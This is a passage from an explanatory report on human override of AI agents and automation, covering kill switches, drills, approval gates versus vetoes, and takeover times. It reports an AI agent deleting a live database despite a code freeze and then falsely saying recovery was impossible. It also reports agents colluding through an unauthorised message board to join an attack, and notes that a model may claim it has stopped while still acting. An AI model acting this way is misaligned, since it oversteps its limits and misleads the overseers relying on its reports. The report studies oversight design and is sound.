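Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each person received. Advisers could override the category, but according to the EDPS, they had too little training and no clear guidelines on when and how to do so.

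### Standard labels and shapes

People who have had no instructions or training may still recognise an emergency stop. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes the large red button near every production machine on a traditional factory floor. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, calls for a red control, with a yellow background if there is one. A single action must trigger the stop, and releasing the button must not by itself restart the machine.

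People can recognise an override button and tell how to use it from its standard shape and colour. A worker who has used one can therefore use another in an unfamiliar factory. Workers can tell much less from the design about when to press the button, though on many machines pressing it too early does little harm.

People who oversee AI systems can't rely on a similar convention. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that no red button can shut off AI, since powerful systems run across many computers. A designer can still put a red button on the screen, but people used to factory machines may expect it to stop everything, including payments already submitted to the bank.

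### The interface

A well-designed screen shows the manager the override, so she does not have to remember it. If each pending payment has a "Reject" button and a deadline beside it, she learns that she has a veto, how to use it and how long it lasts. The screen can also help her see when to use it, for instance by marking a changed account number. Because the screen shows this information every time, her successor will see it too, even if nobody trains him.

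Interfaces fail when the override control is missing, hard to find or crowded by too many other elements. The EDPS recommends clear, simple language that still explains the system in enough detail. It advises against overloading operators with information and says the design should return control early enough for them to react. It also warns that even a colour can push an operator towards accepting a decision hastily. A large green "Continue" above a small grey "Other options" would technically offer the manager an override, but she might never find it.

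A control on the screen doesn't help someone who is looking elsewhere or doesn't know what the system does. Mason and colleagues recommend that carmakers give anyone a simple way to find out which functions a particular car has, with short guides to them. Similarly, a page for an AI agent's users could list what the agent can do without asking and how to prevent, stop or undo each action.

### Practice

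Overseers learn how to work the controls by practising, and they learn when to use them if something goes wrong during practice. Ordinary use teaches them less about rare problems. Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems tested this in an experiment published in 2013, which Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, also covers.

In one study, 51 people read one of three descriptions of an adaptive cruise control. One description was correct, another left out problems that drivers would meet, and the third added problems that would never occur. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks. With experience, all three groups moved towards the correct understanding. The drivers who had read about non-existent problems tended to stop expecting them.

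Beggiato and Krems also gave the drivers a visual task while they drove, assuming that those who expected trouble would spend less time on it. Drivers with the correct description cut back on the task when a difficult situation arose. Drivers whose description left out the problems cut back only after encountering one, and their trust in the system fell and did not recover. Drivers who had expected problems that never occurred were already less alert on the second drive.

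Drivers forget real problems in the same way as fictitious ones. In a second study, fifteen people with no experience of adaptive cruise control read the manual and then drove a real car along the same route ten times in two months. Their learning levelled off after the fifth drive, at about 185 km or three and a half hours. By then they were using the system well, but they tended to forget the limits they had read about and not encountered. Beggiato recommends reminding drivers of these limits periodically, for example on the car's display.

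Neither study measured whether people forget an override, and drivers use their brakes too often to forget them. But a control that someone needs only when a rare problem occurs seems at least as easy to forget as the problem itself. If an invoice agent works well for two years, the manager has no reason to use the reject button or to think about why she might need it.

Longer experience does not fully correct drivers' misunderstandings of a system. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences* (2022) followed 39 drivers for six months after they acquired their first car with adaptive cruise control. On average, they came to understand its limits better, though not as well as a highly trained group in an earlier study. The drivers who knew little did not improve, and some of them were very confident. The mistakes behind such results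 included believing that the system would steer the car and that it worked in all weather (AAA, 2022).

Experience seems to help more when it includes failures. CarPro describes a simulator study in which sixteen drivers' understanding improved after they met a range of situations at the system's limits. The sample was small, but the result fits with Beggiato's. A simulator can expose drivers in an afternoon to a dozen failures of a kind they may not meet for years on real roads.

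### Drills

Organisations can use drills to give overseers experience with an override. Suppose an agent that pays invoices sends a payment to the wrong account about once every five years, at random, and finance managers stay in the job for three years. About 55% of managers (e^(−3/5)) would leave without ever needing the override, and the others would probably use it for the first time in an emergency.

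Airport security uses Threat Image Projection to give screeners practice with rare events. The system inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable intervals, then tells the screener whether she caught them. The EDPS gives it as an example of how to keep operators attentive, alongside short quizzes and simulated faults in other systems. A firm could do something similar by slipping an occasional fake invoice with a changed account number into the batch, and blocking the payment itself if the manager missed it. She would then practise noticing the problem as well as pressing the button, whereas in a drill she knew about in advance she would mostly practise pressing the button.

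Drills also reveal whether the override works. Security chiefs have told the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, that when they tested a kill switch, some AI services could not stop immediately. They had to isolate these services in several steps before they could be confident of having ended them. This evidence is anecdotal, but an organisation would want to discover such a problem before an emergency.

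Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill" for AI agents. The organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it can no longer access any systems and has stopped acting. An agent consists of an AI model and a "harness", the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. Both checks are necessary because the model may output a message that it has stopped while the harness still lets it act.

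*Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* (Tsipursky) describes a drill that begins with harmless simulated changes, some of them queued for later. An authorised employee withdraws the agent's permission halfway through, and the organisation then checks the results without relying on the agent's dashboard. The finance manager's firm could run this drill with dummy payments.

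| What to check | What should happen at the invoice firm |
|---|---|
| Queued actions | The dummy payment scheduled for five o'clock does not go out |
| Credentials | The bank's test system refuses a new instruction from the agent's account |
| Delegated tasks | A second agent, which was writing to suppliers for the first, also stops |
| Logs | The records show when the manager pressed stop and everything that ran afterwards |

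Homeland Security Newswire adds that organisations must test agents together if they will work together. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to work separately communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI would have learned little from stopping one agent about whether it could stop the rest. Organisations should also repeat the test after an incident. In October 2026 three American agencies issued voluntary guidance asking developers of highly capable agents to confirm that shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

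A stand-down drill mainly tests the technology. If engineers run it at the weekend, they learn whether the stop button works, but the finance manager still hasn't pressed it. She has to take part to learn anything from the drill, and so does whoever covers for her when she is on holiday.

### Being told at the moment of need

An overseer who has forgotten about an override can still use it if a message explains it when the problem occurs. For example, the message could read, "This supplier's account number changed yesterday. Press Reject before 17:00 to stop the payment." From this she learns that she has an override, how to use it and by when. The message must reach her in time and name the right control.

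A system can warn its overseer only about problems it detects. The EDPS warns against assuming that automated systems will hand over control in unusual situations. A system may not detect that it has reached the limits of its ability. Even if it registers high uncertainty, it may carry on unless its designers have given it a way to pass the decision to a person. An adaptive cruise control that fails to detect a stationary car will not warn the driver about it, and an invoice agent that classifies a forged account number as genuine will not flag it. The overseer therefore has to rely on what she already knows when the system is wrong with high confidence.

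### When an AI agent gives false information about an override

The overseer of an AI agent can also ask the agent, "Can I undo this?" This is easier than searching a manual and gets a fluent answer within seconds, but the answer may be wrong.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, whose platform lets people create software by describing what they want. NDTV describes the project as a twelve-day experiment. The agent deleted his live database even though he had declared a code freeze, which meant it was not supposed to change anything. SFist (2025) reproduces his 18 July post reporting the deletion and adds that the agent had ignored an instruction to show him all proposed changes first.

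Lemkin then wanted to know whether he could recover the data. By his own account, quoted in LatestLY, the agent told him that Replit's rollback function did not cover databases and that recovery was "impossible in this case" because the agent had destroyed every version. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

Replit's account supports Lemkin's on the main point. In a post on 20 July, its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". He also wrote that Replit had backups and that users could restore a project's entire state with one click if the agent made a mistake. He promised a refund and an investigation, and said Replit was separating development databases from live ones. His post did not discuss what the agent had told Lemkin about the rollback, so the agent's exact wording comes from Lemkin's account.

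The data was recovered after the agent had ruled out recovery, but reports differ on who recovered it. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin did it manually, whereas a passage in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a University of Alicante blog post, credits Replit.

Lemkin called the agent's answer a lie, though Fortune reports that he thought the agent might have made it up or not known about the recovery options. If it didn't know, it need not have intended to deceive him. A language model can produce a plausible statement about databases in general without checking what a particular product supports. Either way, Lemkin had a working override, and the agent had confidently told him he did not. Had he believed it, he might have spent weeks rebuilding the data by hand.

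The Stack criticised him for blithely accepting what the agent told him. That seems harsh, since he later tested the claim, but an agent that has just ignored an instruction is an unreliable source on how to repair the damage. A user in his position should check the provider's documentation or ask its support staff. Before trying a restore, the user should copy whatever data remains, because restoring an old version can overwrite newer work.

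The opposite mistake could cost the finance manager more. Suppose she asks the agent at half past four whether the bank can recall the €40,000 if the new account number turns out to be false. If the agent wrongly says it can, she may let the payment go instead of vetoing it and look into it in the morning, when the bank can't recall it.

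## How does notification turn an approver into an overrider?

The agent's wrong answer about the bank recall costs the manager €40,000 only because the payment goes out unless she stops it. If the payment needed her approval, she could believe the same answer and put off the decision, and the payment would still be unsent in the morning.

A firm can turn an approver into an overrider while changing very little that she sees. Suppose she has approved payments for a year and the firm, tired of the delays, changes a setting so that the agent notifies her of each payment and sends it at five unless she stops it. The messages still come from the same agent, about the same suppliers, at the same time of day. She may have been in the habit of leaving doubtful requests unanswered until she could ring the supplier, but if she does that now, the agent will send the payment instead of waiting for her.

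Human-factors researchers call a similar mistake a mode error, in which the same input has a different effect because the machine is in a different mode. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, gives the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in January 1992. The crew tried to program a 3.0-degree descent, but in the active autopilot mode the entry meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The effect of the manager's silence also depends on a setting, which she may never have seen.

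### Three arrangements for one payment

The agent can ask and wait, notify her and pay unless she vetoes, or pay and then notify her.

| | Ask and wait | Notify, then pay unless vetoed | Pay, then notify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her silence | Blocks the payment | Lets it go out at five | Lets it stand |
| Who has to act | Whoever wants the payment made | Whoever wants it prevented | Whoever wants the money back |
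| How long she has | As long as the supplier will wait | Until five | Until the money moves beyond the bank's reach |
| What she can still save | All €40,000 | All €40,000, if she is in time | Whatever the bank can recover |

When a payment needs the approver's consent, the people who want it have a reason to chase her. The supplier rings, the agent sends a reminder, and a colleague asks what is holding things up. When a payment goes through unless she objects, nobody prompts her to stop the ones that should be stopped, least of all a fraudster. She has to intervene on her own initiative, by a deadline someone else chose.

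*A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) places the same three arrangements on neighbouring levels of a shorter version of the ten-level scale. It reviews 37 accidents in aviation, industry and other fields, and concludes that no single level guarantees safety. It suggests offering several levels and moving back towards manual control in unusual situations that the automation can't handle. For the firm, that could mean notifying the manager of routine payments and asking her about any payment to a new account.

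### What the overrider has to know beforehand

A request for approval shows the manager that she can refuse, but a notification may not, so an overrider relies more on what she already knows. If she reads "Payment of €40,000 scheduled for 17:00", she may think it is only for her information. The message works as a safeguard only if she knows that she can reject the payment and that the agent will treat her silence as consent.

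A good notification can tell an overseer both things, and a bad request can hide the choice, for example by offering only a button marked "OK". If she doesn't realise she can refuse, as an approver she may still press nothing, which leaves the payment waiting, but as an overrider she always lets it through.

### A model of approval and veto

A small model, built for this report with illustrative inputs, separates the effect of the default from the effect of the missing knowledge.

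An agent proposes N actions, of which H are harmful. The overseer examines a share r of the N actions, and each action is equally likely to be examined, whether or not it is harmful. When she examines an action, she catches it with probability d if it is harmful and wrongly rejects it with probability f if it is harmless. The probability that an overrider knows she has a veto is k. The model has no k for an approver, because the request is assumed to make her choice plain.

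Under approval, an action she doesn't examine gets no answer and so doesn't happen. A harmful action goes through only if she examines it and misses the problem:

Harm let through under approval = H·r·(1 − d)

Under veto, she stops a harmful action only if she knows of the veto, examines the action and catches the problem. Everything else goes through:

Harm let through under veto = H·(1 − k·r·d)

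If she is certain to know of the veto, k is 1, and subtracting the first expression from the second gives H − H·r·d − H·r + H·r·d = H·(1 − r). These are the harmful actions that nobody examined. An approver and a fully informed overrider do equally well on the actions they examine, so the gate helps only with unexamined ones.

Requiring approval also blocks harmless actions that nobody examined. It blocks (N − H)·(1 − r + r·f) harmless actions, while a veto blocks (N − H)·k·r·f.

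Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 payments, 20 of them harmful. The manager examines 90%, catches half of the harmful ones she examines and wrongly rejects 1% of the harmless ones. With a gate, 9 harmful payments go through. The gate also blocks about 107 harmless ones, 98 because she never examined them and about 9 because she rejected them by mistake. With a veto she knows about, 11 harmful payments go through and she blocks only the 9 or so harmless ones she rejects by mistake. The gate therefore prevents two more harmful payments and holds up 98 more harmless ones, although she could still approve those later.

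If k falls to 0.8, the veto lets through an average of 12.8 harmful payments per manager. A manager who knows about the veto lets 11 through, while one who doesn't lets all 20 through, however carefully she reads the notifications. With these inputs, telling the uninformed manager about the veto prevents nine harmful payments, more than four times as many as replacing an informed manager's veto with a gate.

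When the manager is notified only after a payment is made, the model needs one more probability, s, the chance that a reversal works. The remaining harm is H·(1 − k·r·d·s), where k now refers to knowledge of the recall. If the bank can recover half of such payments in full and the manager knows to ask, 15.5 of the 20 harmful payments still stand. As s approaches 1, notice after the fact becomes as good as a veto in this model, although the firm is without its money until the bank recovers it.

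### When the delay is worth it

Whether two fewer harmful payments justify 98 delayed ones depends on how much harm each kind does. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) addresses a related question, whether a person or a machine should detect failures, by comparing the expected value of each choice. The calculation uses how often each misses a real failure or raises a false alarm, the benefits and harms of correct and incorrect decisions, and how common failures are. Sheridan and Parasuraman add that the method can compare modes of automation, so it suits the choice between a gate and a veto.

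Let C be the cost of a harmful payment that goes through and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. For a manager who knows of her veto, the gate saves H·(1 − r)·C and costs (N − H)·(1 − r)·B. The factor (1 − r) appears on both sides and cancels, so the gate is better when:

C ÷ B > (N − H) ÷ H

With 20 harmful payments in 1,000, the ratio on the right is 980 ÷ 20, or 49. The gate is worth having if a harmful payment costs more than 49 times as much as a blocked legitimate one. The number of payments she examines affects the size of the gain or loss but not which arrangement is better, as long as she examines only some of them.

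If a fraudulent payment costs the firm the full €40,000, the gate saves money as long as blocking a legitimate payment of that size costs less than about €816. For a €200 stationery order, the limit is about €4, and handling one complaint from the supplier might cost that much. This gives the firm a reason to require approval only above a certain amount.

The answer depends heavily on how common fraud is. One harmful payment in fifty would be alarming at any real firm. At one in 5,000, there are 4,999 harmless payments for each harmful one, so a gate on €40,000 payments is worth having only if each delay costs less than about €8. A firm with few frauds and impatient suppliers may reasonably choose the veto.

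It should first check whether the manager knows about the veto. If k is 0.8 in the original example, the gate prevents 3.8 more harmful payments than the veto and blocks about 100 more harmless ones. The gate then becomes worthwhile at a ratio of about 26, down from 49.

### Pilots who gave consent

The model sets the approver's detection rate at one half, even though she has the proposal in front of her. Pilots asked for their consent often missed problems too. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descent scenarios while responding to clearances, which are instructions from air traffic controllers. Each scenario contained a conflict that gave the pilot a reason to refuse or intervene.

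In an earlier paper, *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, Olson and Sarter (1999) define the two kinds of conflict. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is unsuitable or impossible, as when a pilot is cleared to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automation carries out the instruction in a way the pilot doesn't expect or want, for example by doing more or less than she expected.

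The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, so they did not reject what the automation proposed. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do.

Olson describes a common case of automation doing more than the pilot expects. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers delete the altitude restrictions already stored for the descent, because a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction. If the controller has only moved the aircraft to a parallel runway, the restrictions still apply, but pilots often don't notice that the computer has deleted them. Similarly, when the manager approves one payment to a new account, the invoice agent could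 also save that account as the supplier's default. She would then have unknowingly approved where next month's payment will go.

Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation also contributed to poor detection. The second finding is odd, since one might expect a pilot who distrusts the automation to check it more.

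The amount of work the automation does before the pilot decides also seems to matter. Olson reports a 1999 simulator study in which one system loaded clearances into the flight computer automatically. Pilots using it knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice the impossible descent. When the aircraft then climbed, their interventions were late or misdirected, and some pilots tried to diagnose a fault in the autopilot.

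These publications describe very similar designs and probably share much of their data, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations. The 2001 study shows that an experienced professional with the power and an explicit opportunity to refuse can still consent to something she would have refused had she understood it. It can't show whether overriders would have caught more, because its pilots worked under management by consent.

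The 206 airline pilots surveyed in Olson and Sarter's *Automation management strategies* strongly preferred management by consent, most often because it kept them in control. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when workload or time pressure was high, or when a task was less critical. That makes sense for trivial tasks, but a busy pilot has less time to notice something she should veto. Automation had surprised 78.2% of them at some point, and many found it too easy to override, too difficult, or both.

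### Is a habitual approver only a delay?

An approver who agrees to everything slows the agent down without preventing anything. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. This effect is missing from the model so far, which uses the same r and d for the approver and the overrider.

Suppose instead that the approver answers all 1,000 requests but catches only 13.6% of the harmful ones, a rate measured in one study of people overseeing AI agents. She lets 17.3 of the 20 harmful payments through. If an overrider, who doesn't have to answer anything, examines only 60% of the notifications but catches 70% of the harmful payments among them, she lets 11.6 through. Requiring approval now lets more harmful payments through than allowing an override, and the manager has also had to answer 1,000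 requests.

| Overseer | Share examined (r) | Detection rate (d) | Harmful payments let through | Harmless payments blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approver | 0.9 | 0.5 | 9 | 107 |
| Overrider who knows of the veto | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| Overrider, 80% likely to know of it | 0.9 | 0.5 | 12.8 | 7 |
| Habitual approver | 1 | 0.136 | 17.3 | 10 |
| Selective overrider | 0.6 | 0.7 | 11.6 | 6 |

An overrider can do better than the habitual approver without being especially diligent. The habitual approver stops 13.6% of harmful payments, so an overrider stops more whenever k·r·d exceeds 0.136. If she knows of the veto and catches 70% of the harmful payments she examines, she needs to examine only about a fifth of all harmful payments.

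But the overrider's figures are guesses, and she can become inattentive too. Sheridan and Nadler describe an experiment on air traffic controllers using a highly reliable aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. In one scenario, the aid couldn't detect a conflict because it had no information about a pilot's intention to change course. Controllers noticed the conflict late or missed it, and those who missed it had looked at the radar less often than when working without the aid. If the finance manager similarly comes to trust the agent and examines only 15% of the notifications, she lets 17.9 harmful payments through, slightly more than the habitual approver.

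A defender of the gate can also reply that it still works when the approver is away, since only her answers are habitual. More usefully, the firm can ask her less often. Suppose it can identify 50 risky payments that include 10 of the 20 harmful ones, and it requires her approval only for those 50. She examines 90% of them and detects 70% of the harmful ones she examines. She handles the other 950 payments like the selective overrider in the table. In total, she lets through about 8.5 harmful payments and blocks about 10 harmless ones, both fewer than when she had to approve every payment. The improvement depends on the firm identifying which payments are risky, and on her paying more attention to 50 requests than to 1,000.

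The objection is a good one against gates that require approval for every action, but it is weaker against a gate that requires approval for only a few serious actions, because the approver has the time and a reason to review each one.

### Payments that nobody can recover

If a payment is irreversible, s is zero and notice afterward prevents none of the loss, though it may help the firm block the next fraud.

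A veto can protect an irreversible payment as well as a gate can if the manager sees the message in time. The firm therefore has to consider how often she will be too late and how much one failure would cost. If a single wrong payment could bankrupt the firm, it should use a gate even if a veto has a slightly lower expected cost over 1,000 payments, because the firm may not survive to make them all.

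A notification with a veto window doesn't help much if the window is only a few minutes long. When the message arrives at 16:58 and the payment goes out at 17:00, the manager can formally veto it but may not have time to read the invoice, which is close to learning about the payment afterwards.

### An overseer who is asleep

Suppose the agent works through the batch at night, while the manager is asleep. She examines nothing, so r is zero. A gate holds all 1,000 payments until morning, including the 980 harmless ones. With a veto window that closes at five in the morning, all 1,000 go out, including the 20 harmful ones, however well she knows the veto.

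The approval gate is clearly safer here because most invoices can wait a few hours. Some other actions are more urgent. For example, an agent that detects a stolen account at three in the morning does more good by freezing it immediately than by waiting for permission.

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, analyse a case of this kind, in which the car ahead brakes sharply and a distracted driver doesn't react. The driver's own computer could warn her or apply the brakes itself. For a driver who has taken no action, the probabilities of avoiding an accident are:

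With a warning = P(computer detects the danger) × P(it detects that she isn't braking) × P(she responds to the warning)

With automatic braking = P(computer detects the danger) × P(it detects that she isn't braking)

The warning has an extra step that can fail, so it can't prevent more accidents than automatic braking does. If the computer succeeds at its two tasks 95% and 99% of the time, and 70% of warned drivers respond adequately, the warning avoids about 66% of accidents and automatic braking about 94%. (These percentages are illustrative.)

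However, mistakes do more harm when the computer acts. A false warning is a nuisance, but unnecessary emergency braking could cause the car behind to hit the driver's car. Inagaki and Sheridan also consider a driver who starts to change lanes into the path of a faster vehicle. The computer could briefly ignore her steering, which they call hard protection, or stiffen the wheel slightly so that she can still turn it by pushing harder, which they call soft protection. Hard protection prevents the most accidents, but soft protection lets her override the computer if it is wrong.

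Drivers seem to care about that override. In simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan report, participants readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept a computer that prevented a lane change, even though this intervention prevented more accidents than a warning did. The computer made no errors, so their reluctance wasn't a response to false alarms. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people more easily accept a machine that does what they have failed to do than one that stops them from doing what they want.

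The finance manager's firm can treat her silence as approval for some actions but not others. The agent could freeze a suspicious account immediately and notify her, since she can unfreeze it in the morning, but hold outgoing payments until she wakes up.

### Harmless steps that add up to harm

In the model, each action is harmful or harmless by itself. Suppose the agent makes forty payments of €490 to one new supplier in a month, each just below the €500 limit for approval. No single payment looks alarming, but together they come to €19,600.

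Asking the manager to approve each payment wouldn't necessarily help, because a request to pay €490 looks as ordinary as a notification that €490 was paid. To catch the pattern, she has to remember the earlier payments. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an approver has to keep track of the agent's plan and previous actions while assessing the current decision, and that current interfaces don't support this well. They also cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's stated plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. A manager who approves the plan "pay outstanding small invoices" may feel she has already checked all forty.

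In this case, she could learn more from a weekly summary sent after the payments than from forty requests sent before them, because the summary would show the supplier's total. But it would come too late to stop those payments. A gate on the running total avoids that problem by requiring her approval once the supplier has received, say, €2,000 in a month. She then makes one decision about the pattern while the amount at risk is still small.

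### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* attributes the shooting to the misidentification of the aircraft as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said there was no single cause and listed the failure of the aircraft's friend-or-foe identification system as a contributory factor. Eleven days later, according to The Register (2004), two Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Nathan White.

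The Patriot shootings look like the worst case for a veto, in which the system fires because nobody stops it in time. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) describe a semi-automatic mode, in which the crew responds to the system's queries, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages targets without input from the crew. According to the slides, the shootings are "believed" to have happened in automatic mode. MIT Technology Review reports that the Defense Science Board, a task force appointed by the US Department of Defense, similarly criticized the American batteries' operating protocol as "largely automatic".

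Official accounts of the Tornado incident instead say that the crew fired. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had acted in what they saw as self-defence and had followed their procedures. FlightGlobal also writes that newly trained operators destroyed the aircraft. It says the battery was in "autonomous mode" because vital communications equipment was still on its way to the Gulf. The phrase seems to mean that the battery was cut off from other units, which is a separate matter from whether its crew had to approve a launch.

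It is therefore uncertain whether the crew approved the machine's mistake or failed to veto it. How long they had is also unclear. Cummings and Bruni say a Patriot operator has about 15 seconds to veto, while The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reports that the crew had 60 seconds to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that three minutes passed between the Tornado's classification as a missile and its destruction. These figures may measure different intervals.

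Under either arrangement, the crew had little chance of detecting the error. The Cove explains that their radar screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight towards them, and that the system used very broad criteria to classify targets as such missiles. A crew that checks a proposal against the same faulty evidence that produced it will usually agree with it, so requiring the crew's approval might not have been enough to save the Tornado.

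An approval gate would have made a difference to a crew that had doubts but ran out of time to resolve them, because the system would have held fire without their approval. But if the object had been a real anti-radiation missile, it could then have killed the crew. Neither default was safe, and the best remedy was better information about what was approaching.

### Who is responsible for an action nobody vetoed?

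If the manager approves a fraudulent payment, the decision is recorded under her name. If she doesn't veto one, the firm can still argue that she chose to allow it, because she had the information and the authority to prevent it. On this view, each notification transfers some responsibility to the person who receives it.

The argument is reasonable if she knew about the veto, had time to use it and could see what was wrong, but much less so if any of those conditions fails. Inagaki and Sheridan warn against blaming a person merely because she had full authority, when she had too little time to decide and act. A manager who receives 200 notifications ten minutes before the payments go out is in much the same position.

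Olson describes a "double bind" in which an operator is responsible for a system but lacks the authority to take every action she might need. She can lack this authority even when no rule or mechanism stops her, because an override may demand more than she can manage. In a study of pilots that he cites, more than 75% of the reported problems with overriding automation involved reprogramming it, not taking manual control. Similarly, the manager may be able to reject a payment easily but not know how to stop the agent from resubmitting it.

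If the manager couldn't reasonably have used the veto, whoever decided that her silence would count as consent is more responsible than she is. That person chose the deadline, the number of notifications and whether to tell her that the arrangement had changed. Perez observes that legal provisions requiring a way to stop an AI system rarely specify who is accountable if nobody acts in time. A firm that replaces its approval gate with notifications can settle at least part of this question by recording who made the change and confirming that the manager understands what will now happen if she doesn't reply.

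## What must a notification say, and when must it arrive?

Even if the firm has told the manager that her silence counts as consent, she still has work to do when a notification arrives. She has to notice the message, understand it, judge whether the payment is wrong, find the control and use it, and then wait for the bank to respond. She can prevent the payment only if the veto window is longer than all six steps together:

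Veto window > time to notice + understand + judge + find the control + act + get a response

In the invoice example, the agent might send its message at two o'clock for a payment that leaves at five. With illustrative durations, her afternoon looks like this:

| Step | What happens | Minutes | Finished at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | She comes out of a meeting and sees the message | 50 | 14:50 |
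| Understand | She reads that €40,000 will go to a new account | 2 | 14:52 |
| Judge | She rings the supplier and waits for a call back | 40 | 15:32 |
| Find the control | She opens the bank's portal and logs in | 5 | 15:37 |
| Act | She rejects the payment | 1 | 15:38 |
| Get a response | The bank confirms that it has cancelled the payment | 10 | 15:48 |

The whole sequence takes 108 minutes and leaves her 72 to spare. If the agent had sent the message at 16:00, the same steps would have lasted until 17:48, after the money had gone. It had to send the message by 15:12 to give her enough time. Reading, logging in and pressing the button take only eight of the 108 minutes, so a faster portal would help her less than a message she notices sooner.

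She could save 40 minutes by stopping the payment first and ringing the supplier afterwards. A "Hold" button would let her do this without rejecting the invoice, and would in effect make her an approver again for that payment. If the invoice is genuine, the supplier may wait a day longer for its money.

Designers can easily forget to show the overseer the bank's response. Pressing "Reject" only sends an instruction, and the payment isn't stopped until the bank acts on it. The confirmation should therefore come from the bank, not the agent, and should be due early enough that the overseer still has time to call the bank if it doesn't arrive.

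### How long drivers take to regain control

Researchers have timed these steps most thoroughly in automated driving, where the driver may have only seconds to act. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined the results of 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. They measured takeover time from a takeover request, or a critical event on the road, to the moment the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. In between, the driver has to perceive the signal, make sense of it, choose a response and return her hands and feet to the controls. Takeover time therefore covers the first five steps in the manager's table but not the last.

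The studies yielded 520 average takeover times from 4,556 participants. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, but they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers in the slowest group had a 60-second countdown and felt little need to hurry.

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiments, which gives a better idea of what causes the differences.

| Condition | Compared with | Average change in takeover time |
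|---|---|---|
| A long time budget | A short one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | Not using one | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | Alert, with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic | No traffic | +0.49 s |
| A visual task, hands free | No other task | +0.29 s |
| A chance to anticipate the request | No such chance | −0.54 s |
| Any takeover request | None | −0.58 s |
| A second takeover | The first | −1.00 s |
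| A request by sound or vibration | A visual request only | −1.41 s |

Age had no consistent effect. The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation, and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies, but they still make sense for other overseers. A manager looking at a spreadsheet may not see a silent message in another window. She will probably also respond faster if she has vetoed a payment before, which is another reason for drills.

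### Why a fast response is not always a good one

Drivers who have more time take longer to respond, but not necessarily because they are less able. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a driver's ability to respond quickly from her motivation to do so. A driver with time to spare can check her mirrors and adjust her seat before she takes the wheel. Short takeover times tend to occur in emergencies, and several studies found fast but hazardous responses, with severe braking or steering. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise engineers to give drivers enough time instead of aiming for the lowest possible average takeover time.

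According to the research reviewed in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers who were more aware of their surroundings put their hands back on the wheel sooner, but they did not always complete the takeover faster or perform it better, especially in complex situations. Mental load seemed to matter more than awareness for the quality of the takeover. If the same is true of the finance manager, a clear message will help her less when she is dealing with six other problems.

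*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles and divides the time budget into the takeover time, which ends at the driver's first input, and a buffer after it. In the studies from which both could be calculated, the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer 6.00 seconds. By this estimate, a driver needs more than twice as long after her first input as before it. The estimate is rough because the studies covered different situations and recommended budgets for different reasons, such as safety, efficiency or comfort.

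Those recommended budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, and Liang and colleagues conclude that no fixed budget suits everyone. Seven seconds is a common choice, but one study in their review suggested that it may be too short for most drivers, while another found it too long at 80 km/h. Drivers may also mistake very early requests for false alarms. A manager who hears on Monday about a payment due on Friday might similarly put the message aside and forget it, so a firm that notifies her early should also remind her.

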